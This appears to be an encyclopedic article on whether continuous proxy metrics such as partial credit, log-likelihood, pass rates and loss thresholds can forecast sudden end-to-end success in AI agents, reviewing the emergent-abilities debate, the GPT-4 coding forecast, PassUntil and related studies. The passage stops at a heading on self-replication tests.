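# Continuous proxy metrics as predictors of sudden success in AI agents

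## Why agent success can look sudden, and what a useful predictor must do

Continuous proxy metrics are graded scores that track an AI agent's progress on tasks it cannot yet finish. An agent may fail a long task on every attempt through several generations of models, then begin to finish it within one or two releases. The success rate gives no warning of this because it stays at zero until the agent first succeeds. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that change earlier, such as the share of a task the agent completes or the probability its model assigns to a correct solution. They disagree about whether such measures forecast success or only make it look less abrupt afterwards.

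*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts what it does next to the feedback. The agents discussed here consist of a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a harness. The harness, which many papers call scaffolding, is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, runs tools such as a web browser for the model, and keeps the loop of reasoning, acting and observing going without a person.

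End-to-end success means that the agent finishes the whole task unaided in one run. Evaluators score each run 1 for success or 0 for failure. The result depends on the token budget and elicitation as well as the model. The token budget is the amount of text the agent may read and write before evaluators stop the run. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, software and a computing budget to bring out what the model can do.

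A proxy metric is a graded measure that stands in for end-to-end success because it moves while success is still at or near zero. It counts as a leading indicator only if its movement comes before the change in success and allows a forecast of that change. The proxies in common use are these:

- Partial credit is a score for the share of a task's checkpoints or requirements that a run meets.
- A milestone is an intermediate state on the way through a task. Evaluators can score progress there, or start the agent from it.
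- Per-step reliability is the probability that an agent gets one step right, given that it has reached that step.
- Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a given text, such as a correct solution.
- Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.
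- A general capability score combines a model's results on many different tests into one number.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about sudden success began with language models that answered single questions, before agents were common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Its definition includes the claim that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. As scale increases, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

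Arithmetic was a leading example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Flat scores are also easy to misread. Even at its full 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed building a different kind of model of similar size. Google's later PaLM model, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

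Wei and colleagues noted that the scoring might partly explain the jumps. If a long answer earns a point only when every character matches, steady improvement may not show in the score until the last errors are gone. But they thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also checked a smoother measure, cross-entropy loss, on six of the tasks that had shown jumps. This loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, improved among small models whose ordinary scores had not moved, but it did not let them predict the scale at which the ordinary score would rise sharply.

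Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model. They started from the well-established finding that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly with its size. Suppose that the loss follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability p of producing one correct token is then

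p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now take an answer L tokens long. If errors on different tokens are independent, the two ways of scoring it give

exact match ≈ p^L

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the chance p of getting each token right rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the expected number of errors in a five-token answer also falls in equal steps, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The exact-match rate rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The model has improved steadily, but the exact-match rates look like the arrival of a new ability, especially if the researcher has tested only a few model sizes.

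The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped suddenly as model size increased, but scoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed gradual improvement. They then generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

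Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to other model families, so for those they used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities on the benchmark, over 92% of the cases came from two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump in the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also argued that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, a few striking jumps should appear by chance.

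In their last experiment, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

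These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every jump arises this way. The paper explicitly avoids claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". For someone who has to plan for a model's next ability, the experiments do not justify dropping the worry about unpredictable abilities, though the institute's article suggested that one perhaps could.

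### All-or-nothing outcomes and smooth substitutes

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be poor evidence of whether the model can add. Wei granted that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let researchers predict the exact-match score, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one did.

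Schaeffer and colleagues explained known jumps in success by showing that one could find a measure that rose gradually. To forecast the next jump, a researcher would have to choose the measure beforehand, extend its curve, and convert the result back into a success rate.

Token edit distance is a poor proxy for success, at least in arithmetic. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one edit from the correct answer but off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also object to the evidence from the enlarged test, which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted on a logarithmic scale. A rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between one model size and the next looks gradual on that scale, but most people would still call it a jump.

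*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem with a word-unscrambling task, on which exact-match accuracy jumps. Token edit distance improved steadily at first and then went flat. It hardly separated hard questions from easy ones, and it correlated poorly with exact match. The paper also tests a smoother measure based on answer similarity, but concludes that converting even a precise prediction of it back into accuracy would be too noisy.

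*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring, for five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log-likelihood of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Accuracy, however, also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change as models grow and which the log-likelihood of the correct answer does not measure. Once the researchers rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 over the available options, only 40% of the questions kept a correlation that high, and accuracy did worse still. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability. A metric can therefore be continuous, and even remove the appearance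 of a jump, but still be hard to forecast.

Graded metrics are not always smooth either. Wei and colleagues had already found tasks on which partial-credit scores jumped at the same scale as exact match. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a jump in the Brier score once pre-training loss drops below a threshold, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes during training in several continuous statistics that do not appear in the usual loss curves. Berti and colleagues also cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which they count as a continuous metric, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. BLEU compares runs of consecutive words with a reference translation, and simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggest that it is itself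 a sharp metric, because a slight rise in the error rate per token makes it drop steeply.

Whether a model succeeds can also depend on luck in training. In their survey, Berti and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, most models had either learned the task or failed to, with few in between. Success therefore looked like a jump in any single model, although the proportion of models that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If large models behave this way, a forecaster could at best give the probability that the next one will succeed. Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang (2025) tested for sharp transitions across several thousand public models and found none on any of twelve benchmarks. This suggests that the famous jumps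 partly reflect the small number of flagship models on the usual graphs.

### What changes when the task has many steps

With agents, probabilities multiply across actions as well as tokens. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, illustrates the effect with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the bar changes quickly when that height is near a metre. The post accepts the mathematics of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo but argues that the sharp curve describes something that matters, because real tasks that involve reasoning often require many things to go right in sequence. People also may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

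Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, apply the point to agents directly: one mistake can derail a whole run, so a slight fall in the error rate can bring a dramatic rise in task success. In the simplest case a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each does so with probability p, independently of the rest. Then

success = p^n

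log(success) = n log p.

The table shows this calculation for a 32-step task. It includes the average share of steps an agent would complete before its first failure, which is what a partial-credit score would measure on a strictly sequential task.

| Per-step reliability (p) | Average share of steps completed | Natural logarithm of success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12% | −7.1 | 0.08% |
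| 0.90 | 27% | −3.4 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 48% | −1.6 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 73% | −0.6 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 85% | −0.3 | 72% |

As the per-step success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of completed steps more than doubles, while task success rises from less than one run in a thousand to about one in thirty. Most evaluations would miss that change in task success. An evaluator who runs the second agent 20 times has a roughly even chance of seeing no successes, and would then report zero for both agents. From 0.90 to 0.99, the agent improves by only nine percentage points on each step, but someone who tracks only finished tasks sees it go from almost always failing to being fairly dependable.

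The logarithm of the success rate changes more regularly than the rate itself. When errors are rare, it is close to −n times the error rate, where n is the number of steps in the task. Halving the error rate therefore roughly halves the logarithm's distance from zero, even if no one has yet seen the agent finish the task. By the same approximation, an agent must keep its error rate to about 2.1% per step to finish 32 steps half the time, and to about 1.1% to finish 64. Steady reductions in the error rate would therefore appear as steady growth in the length of task an agent can manage, which is one reason to measure time horizons.

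### Where an average misleads

Real steps differ in difficulty, so the formula becomes a product of different probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Their average can be a very poor predictor of that product.

Suppose an agent performs nine steps of a ten-step task with a reliability of 0.99 each and the tenth with a reliability of 0.01. Its average reliability is 0.89, which suggests that it can almost do the task, but multiplying the ten reliabilities gives an end-to-end success rate of 0.9%. If the next model improves only the hard step, to 0.9, the average rises from 0.89 to 0.98, which many people would attribute to noise, while end-to-end success rises from 0.9% to 82%.

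Adding up the logarithms also shows where the difficulty lies, since the hard step contributes −4.6 of the total of −4.7 before the improvement. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product, rises from 0.63 to 0.98. But evaluators need an estimate of the hard step's reliability to compute any of these numbers, and at a reliability of 0.01 an agent needs about 100 tries at that step to succeed once. If evaluators see no success there, the logarithm is undefined and the formula can give only an upper limit as a forecast.

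The position of the hard step also affects the partial-credit score. The agent completes 86% of the steps on average before it fails if the hard step comes last, but about 1% if it comes first, even though its probability of finishing is 0.9% in both cases. An agent that scores 86% may therefore be about to succeed, or it may have reached the only serious obstacle in the task, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. The evaluator also can't use the formula to predict when a developer will find the training method or tool that gets a model past that obstacle. In the worst case, the decisive step is missing from the list of steps because nobody thought to include it.

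### Recovery and correlated errors

The formula p^n assumes that every error is fatal, but agents can often notice an error and try again. If an agent always notices, and a second try has the same chance as the first, a step with a reliability of 0.90 succeeds within two tries with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Over 32 steps, allowing the second try raises success from 3% to 72%. If the agent notices only half of its errors, the effective reliability is 0.945 and success is about 16%. A new model could therefore improve sharply on long tasks by getting better at checking its own work, even if it gets steps right the first time no more often than before. A proxy that counts only first attempts would miss this improvement.

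Many tasks also have more than one route to the end, which can make the product formula underestimate success. Højmark and colleagues tested the formula on tasks they had chosen to be highly sequential, most of them from a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. They used 100 samples per milestone to estimate the agent's chance of reaching it from the previous one, then compared the product of those chances with the results of 100 complete runs. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the product agreed with the complete runs on all tasks but one. When they graded only the final answer, as most users would, the product was too low because the agents had found routes that skipped milestones. For seven of ten tasks, the real success rate lay outside the estimate's confidence interval. They expect the error to grow in larger tasks such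 as debugging a big codebase, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several problems.

Errors are also correlated, since an agent that misunderstands a task tends to get many of its steps wrong, while one that understands it may get nearly all of them right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that independence does not hold even for tokens, and that a constant error rate is "empirically false". Suppose an agent's reliability per step is 0.99 on half of a set of 32-step tasks and 0.81 on the other half. Its average reliability is 0.90, for which the simple formula gives a success rate of 3%, but the true rate is 36%, nearly all of it from the easier half. Such variation always raises the true success rate above the figure calculated from the average, and it makes the rise across a set of tasks more gradual than the formula implies.

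Correlation between milestones does not bias a product of conditional success rates. If every milestone is necessary, and evaluators start the agent at each one from states it reached by itself, the product exactly equals the overall success rate. Errors arise when evaluators use one average rate for all the steps, or test a step from a starting point that a person has prepared. If an agent does better from a clean start than from the half-finished files and mistaken notes it may have left itself, the product will be too high.

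### Four tests for a proxy

A proxy can fail as a predictor in several distinct ways, so it helps to put the same questions to every case.

1. Did the researchers fix the proxy beforehand? Anyone who already knows when success arrived, and has dozens of metrics to choose from, can probably find one that rose earlier. The same freedom exists in deciding where to place milestones and how many points each should earn. A proxy chosen afterwards may give a correct explanation of the change, but it has not been at risk of being wrong.

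2. Did it move while end-to-end success was at zero? The number of runs matters here, because zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of several percent. A score that climbs only when success climbs adds detail and gives no warning. The loss that Wei and colleagues measured on their six tasks passes this test, and it still did not tell them when the jump would come.

3. Was there a stated mapping from the proxy to success? Somebody has to say what value of the proxy corresponds to what success rate. The product formula is one such mapping, with assumptions that evaluators can check. A report that partial credit has risen from 30% to 50% contains none, and a reader cannot tell from it whether success is one model away or five.

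4. Did a dated forecast beat simple extrapolation? A forecaster should name a date or a model and a success rate, and then do better than someone who merely extends the existing success figures or assumes that nothing will change. A backtest, which checks a method on past data using only what was known at the time, is the next best thing, though the person who designs it usually knows how the story ended. The comparison also has to hold the token budget and the elicitation fixed, or allow for changes in them, since an agent that gets ten times the budget may start to finish a task with no improvement in the model at all.

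## Log-likelihood and log pass rate: forecasts made from smaller models

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers try to predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones. OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, the company recorded predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. In each exercise, the model writes a Python function from a description, and evaluators run tests on it. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass.

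### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI did not extend a curve of pass rates. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms, and fitted a power law to the result:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from smaller models. The relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

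An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a small model's mean log pass rate is −5, and each tenfold increase in compute halves it. The first four models then score −5, −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625, which correspond to pass rates of 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 54%. The logarithms shrink by the same factor each time, but the pass rates seem to start slowly and then take off, and someone who had seen only the first two pass rates would not know which curve to draw through them.

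The logarithm also gives hard problems more weight. If a model's pass rate on one problem rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the average pass rate barely changes, but the logarithm for that problem rises by 2.3, as much as it would if the pass rate rose from 5% to 50%.

Because zero has no logarithm, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems. The forecast for that group was very accurate, although the models used to make it had used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other groups did almost as well, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

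This forecast was made in advance, with a formula that anyone can check against the outcome, and it covers a very large gap in compute. It did not predict success from a starting pass rate of zero, because the selection rule removed every problem on which that could have happened. A pass rate of one in several thousand would look like zero in an ordinary evaluation, so the method extends the range of measurement, but only down to the level at which the small models occasionally succeed.

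A forecast of the mean log pass rate also doesn't fully determine the average pass rate. Suppose two problems have pass rates of 90% and 0.1%. Their average is 45%, but their mean log pass rate corresponds to a pass rate of 3%. If both problems had pass rates of 3%, the mean log pass rate would be the same, but the average would be 3%. To recover the average, a forecaster needs to know how difficulty varies across the problems. Grouping problems of similar difficulty narrows the gap between the two measures but doesn't eliminate it.

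OpenAI also gave an example of a task on which performance was hard to predict. Hindsight Neglect comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and its result, and must judge whether the bet was good given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

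Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the full method behind its forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the forecasts or test the method on other benchmarks.

### PassUntil and very low pass rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made an open attempt at the same thing. They wanted to measure pass rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, does not fix the number of attempts in advance. The evaluator generates an answer, checks it immediately, and continues until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, then

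estimated pass rate = r / K.

The researchers set r at 1 or 2 to save computing time, and capped K at a large number such as 100,000. In a pilot, they tested four small public models on questions about dates and about films described in emoji. Both tasks were very hard for models of that size, but the models got most of the questions right at least once when given up to 10,000 attempts.

Stopping at the first success gives a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the first success has a 5% chance of coming within about 500 attempts and a 5% chance of taking more than about 30,000. Averaging over many problems reduces the scatter but leaves an upward bias, because an early success raises the average by more than a late one lowers it.

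For the main experiment, the researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They assumed that the pass rate follows

pass rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, with model size in place of compute. They fitted it to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of the largest model. They did this once with the average pass rate for the whole test, and once with separate curves for the individual questions, since easy questions may reach a high pass rate while hard ones have hardly moved. The table gives errors relative to the actual rate.

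| Test and model series | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Error | Forecast from individual questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | +9% | 5.99% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | +21% | 4.40% | +3% |
| Date questions, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Emoji films, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

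The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of the four results from the more elaborate version of its method, and is probably partly luck. The other errors are still small enough to be useful. But the largest model predicted had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used about 2.6 times the compute, compared with a thousand times in the GPT-4 forecast. The actual pass rates were all 6% or lower, so the experiment does not show that the formula could predict when success becomes reliable.

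For questions that the small models almost never answered correctly, even PassUntil gave too few successes to fit a curve, so the researchers used log-likelihood. They used the easier questions to estimate how a model's loss on the reference answer relates to its pass rate, extrapolated the loss on the hard questions to the larger model, and converted that loss into a pass rate. They stress that the loss alone would not have been enough. A loss of 1.0 can't be converted into a success rate until someone has measured both on the same kind of question, and even then two questions with the same loss can have different pass rates.

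### When progress speeds up

Hu and colleagues found that some tasks do not follow their formula. They tested eight small tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, progress accelerated with model size more than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts, so some points on the curve were missing. The researchers could fit a curve to the five accelerating tasks afterwards, but they do not claim to predict them in advance.

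Their explanation is relevant to agents, although they tested only short questions. They prove that if each step of a task improves according to the formula and the model has to get every step right, success on the whole task improves more and more slowly relative to the formula. At first the easy steps drive the improvement, and later the hardest step limits it. Having many steps therefore cannot by itself explain the acceleration they saw. This is consistent with the steep rise in p^n described earlier, because even a curve that follows the formula rises steeply when plotted as a plain pass rate.

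They then considered a model with several internal mechanisms, each of which can solve the problem. The overall pass rate follows whichever mechanism is best. One may be better in small models but improve slowly, while another starts from almost nothing and improves quickly. Once the second overtakes the first, progress speeds up, and a curve fitted before that point describes the first mechanism, which no longer determines the pass rate. The researchers call their support for this explanation superficial, because a curve that fits well does not show that such mechanisms exist. A curve with two mechanisms also has more free parameters, so it would be expected to fit better anyway. The same mathematics applies to an agent with two routes through a task, one of which only a stronger model can follow.

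### How accuracy comes apart from log-likelihood

Measuring log-likelihood is far cheaper than generating 100,000 answers. An evaluator runs the model over a known correct answer once and reads off the probability the model gives it, which is never exactly zero. The trouble lies in converting that number into success. In their 2024 paper on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the conversion step by step:

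1. The model gives a log-likelihood to the text of the correct option. Its exponential is the probability of that text among everything the model could have written.
2. Evaluators calculate the same probability for each wrong option, and divide the correct option's probability by the total for all the options.
3. They take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.
4. They score the answer 1 if it is the correct option and 0 otherwise.

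The result of the first step follows compute closely, but the second and third steps also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.01 and each of three wrong options 0.002, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.02 but one of the wrong options 0.03, so it chooses incorrectly. The log-likelihood of the correct answer has improved from −4.6 to −3.9, while the score has fallen from 1 to 0.

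The researchers make the same point with a four-option question on which a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. It always chooses the correct option if that option's probability is above 0.5, and never does if it is below 0.25. Between those limits, the score depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

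Such shifts don't cancel out over a large test, because the score is not proportional to the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only when one of them is close in probability to the correct option. The researchers also found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately.

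### Loss thresholds and finetuning

Instead of scoring individual answers, a forecaster could use the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two exam benchmarks and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

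For the exam benchmarks, the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave the correct answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model that starts out confidently wrong can improve its score just by becoming uncertain. On a four-option question, giving every option 25% yields a Brier score of 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than they would have by giving every option equal probability. By the tests set out earlier, the Brier score moved while success was at chance, but its improvement was not evidence that the models were learning to answer.

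The loss fell the whole time, but its curve showed nothing unusual at 2.2, and the researchers learned the threshold only by training models that crossed it. Another developer cannot simply adopt the number, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which loss and capability corresponded across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. Companies change their data between generations, so this condition often fails for the models that people most want to forecast.

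Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate such a threshold before any model reaches it. They finetuned small models, training them further on examples of a task. These models began to improve on the task at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more finetuning examples, the improvement began at an even higher loss.

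Their method finetunes the same small models on different amounts of data, records where improvement begins in each case, and fits the curve

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C.

E(D) is the loss at which performance rises above chance after finetuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the threshold for a model without finetuning.

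The researchers tested this on four language benchmarks. They fitted the curve to checkpoints (saved stages of training) that scored at or very near chance, all from a model with 3 billion parameters, and compared the predictions with results from models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They then removed the strongest small checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On the exam benchmark, it predicted the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 for mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

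This is a backtest, since the larger models already existed, but it addresses the hardest case, in which every model available to the forecaster performs at chance. It predicts only where improvement starts, not how fast success rises afterwards. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also wider than it seems. The researchers applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved APPS problems only 0.16% of the time. They put the threshold 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the prediction, because it concerns a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data, and no such model exists.

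These successes come from tasks that researchers selected or that turned out to suit the method. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to see how common they are on "downstream" tasks, the tasks on which people test a model after pre-training. Performance, once suitably transformed, closely followed a linear trend in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. A forecaster facing a new task with no record of success does not know whether it belongs to the 39%.

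### From short answers to agents

HumanEval attempts take seconds and computers can check them, so evaluators can afford tens of thousands of attempts. An agent's run may take hours. If each run costs $10, 100,000 runs of a single task cost a million dollars per model. PassUntil could still work for short agent tasks or individual steps, but evaluators will seldom be able to measure a pass rate of one in 100,000 on a long task.

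Log-likelihood would be much cheaper. An evaluator could take a trajectory, the record of a successful run, and calculate how probable the model finds each action in it:

log P(trajectory) = Σ log P(action t | the task and everything before step t)

The sum covers only the agent's actions, because the environment produces the rest of the text. Computing it doesn't require a working harness or a model that can follow instructions, so a developer could apply it to a base model, which has been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as an assistant or agent.

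The level of this score is almost useless for estimating the probability of success. If a successful run contains 1,000 tokens of actions and the model's log-likelihood averages −0.1 per token, the typical token has a probability of about 90%. The total is −100, so the probability of reproducing the whole run is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent might still finish the task half the time by other routes, because its probability of success is the sum of the probabilities of all successful runs, and the recorded run is one of an enormous number.

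Hu and colleagues gave this as their reason for generating answers instead of calculating the probability of a reference solution, even for short problems. They add that a model can produce the same text from different token sequences. For example, several sequences of GPT-4's tokens spell "123". Successful agent runs can differ much more. One may read the error message first and another the source code, and they may use different commands for the same purpose. If a new model tends to use a better method than the recorded one, the log-likelihood it assigns to the recording can fall while its success rate rises.

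At every step of a recorded run, the evaluator gives the model the correct history and asks for the next action, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The score therefore misses any improvement in recovering from errors, and it doesn't show whether the model tends to drift into situations that aren't in the recording. Averaging over tokens can also hide how well the model does on the few that matter, such as those that name the right file.

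These objections apply less to changes in log-likelihood than to its absolute level. It might still be a good proxy if evaluators used many different successful runs, looked separately at the decisive steps, and estimated its relationship with success from tasks that agents can already finish. Expert best-of-N, in which a person chooses among an agent's proposed next steps, also uses model probabilities and belongs with the self-replication tests.

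*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tests base models on questions made from recorded runs, though it does not use log-likelihood. Its 5,982 questions come from successful attempts by people and agents at software engineering and at "deep research", which involves searching the web and writing an answer or report. In some questions, the model sees the first steps of a run and must give the next plan or command. In others, it must find a bug or identify which statements a web page supports.

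Where several plans might work, the researchers used multiple-choice questions, with the plan from the successful run as the correct answer. For many questions, they had a language model create the wrong options by damaging that plan, for example by removing or reordering steps. This ensures that one option is best, but recognising a damaged plan is easier than coming up with a sound one. For short commands, the base model had to write the answer itself, and the researchers required an exact match. The best of the 14 models matched only 43% of the commands for setting up software and 30% of those for fixing bugs, though some of the mismatches may be commands that would also have worked.

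Qin and colleagues then compared the base models' scores with the results of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, on which agents fix real problems in software projects. The general tests that developers normally use during pre-training predicted these results poorly. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on a broad exam benchmark differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The new test correlated much more strongly with agent success, and the correlation rose further after the researchers removed the questions with very long inputs.

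This is evidence that questions taken from agents' work provide information that general exams don't. It is weaker evidence that scores on those questions can predict agents' success in advance, because the researchers compared existing models whose success rates were already known, and they decided to remove the long questions after seeing the results. They made no forecast for a model that nobody had yet turned into an agent. The base models' developers had also trained them on different data, and some had deliberately included agent material. Such material could raise scores on questions about agents' next steps more than it raises the ability to finish a task, or the other way round.

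The new score is not smooth either. Among the Qwen3 models, the average on the software questions was 24% at 1.7 billion parameters, 39% at 4 billion, and 42% at both 8 and 30 billion. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a minimum size for agent abilities. For forecasting, it means that the proxy itself jumps and then levels off, barely separating the 8-billion-parameter model from the 30-billion-parameter one (though the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time). Some components separate models even less, such as choosing test cases for a bug, where every model scored between 21% and 29%. On writing the next bug-fixing command, the largest GLM-4.5 model scored exactly zero while the smaller one scored 27%, which looks more like trouble with the format or the long input than a real difference in ability.

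Finetuning might be another way to extend these methods to agents, but Snell and colleagues warn that it could work less well for them, because agents have to combine many skills and training on one task may not teach those skills. Their method also often needed a few hundred examples of a task before the shift became visible. For a task that no agent has ever finished, somebody would have to produce those examples by hand.

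None of these studies makes a dated forecast of agents' end-to-end success from log-likelihood. The GPT-4 forecast is the closest in form, but it covers single functions and uses counts of passing answers instead of log-likelihood. To forecast agents' success, a developer would measure the log-likelihood that successive base models assign to a fixed set of successful runs, state the success rate expected of the next agent, and then measure the actual rate with the same harness and token budget. For tasks where agents' success rate is still zero, the successful runs would have to come from people, who may work in ways that no agent ever does.

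## Milestones and subtasks in self-replication tests

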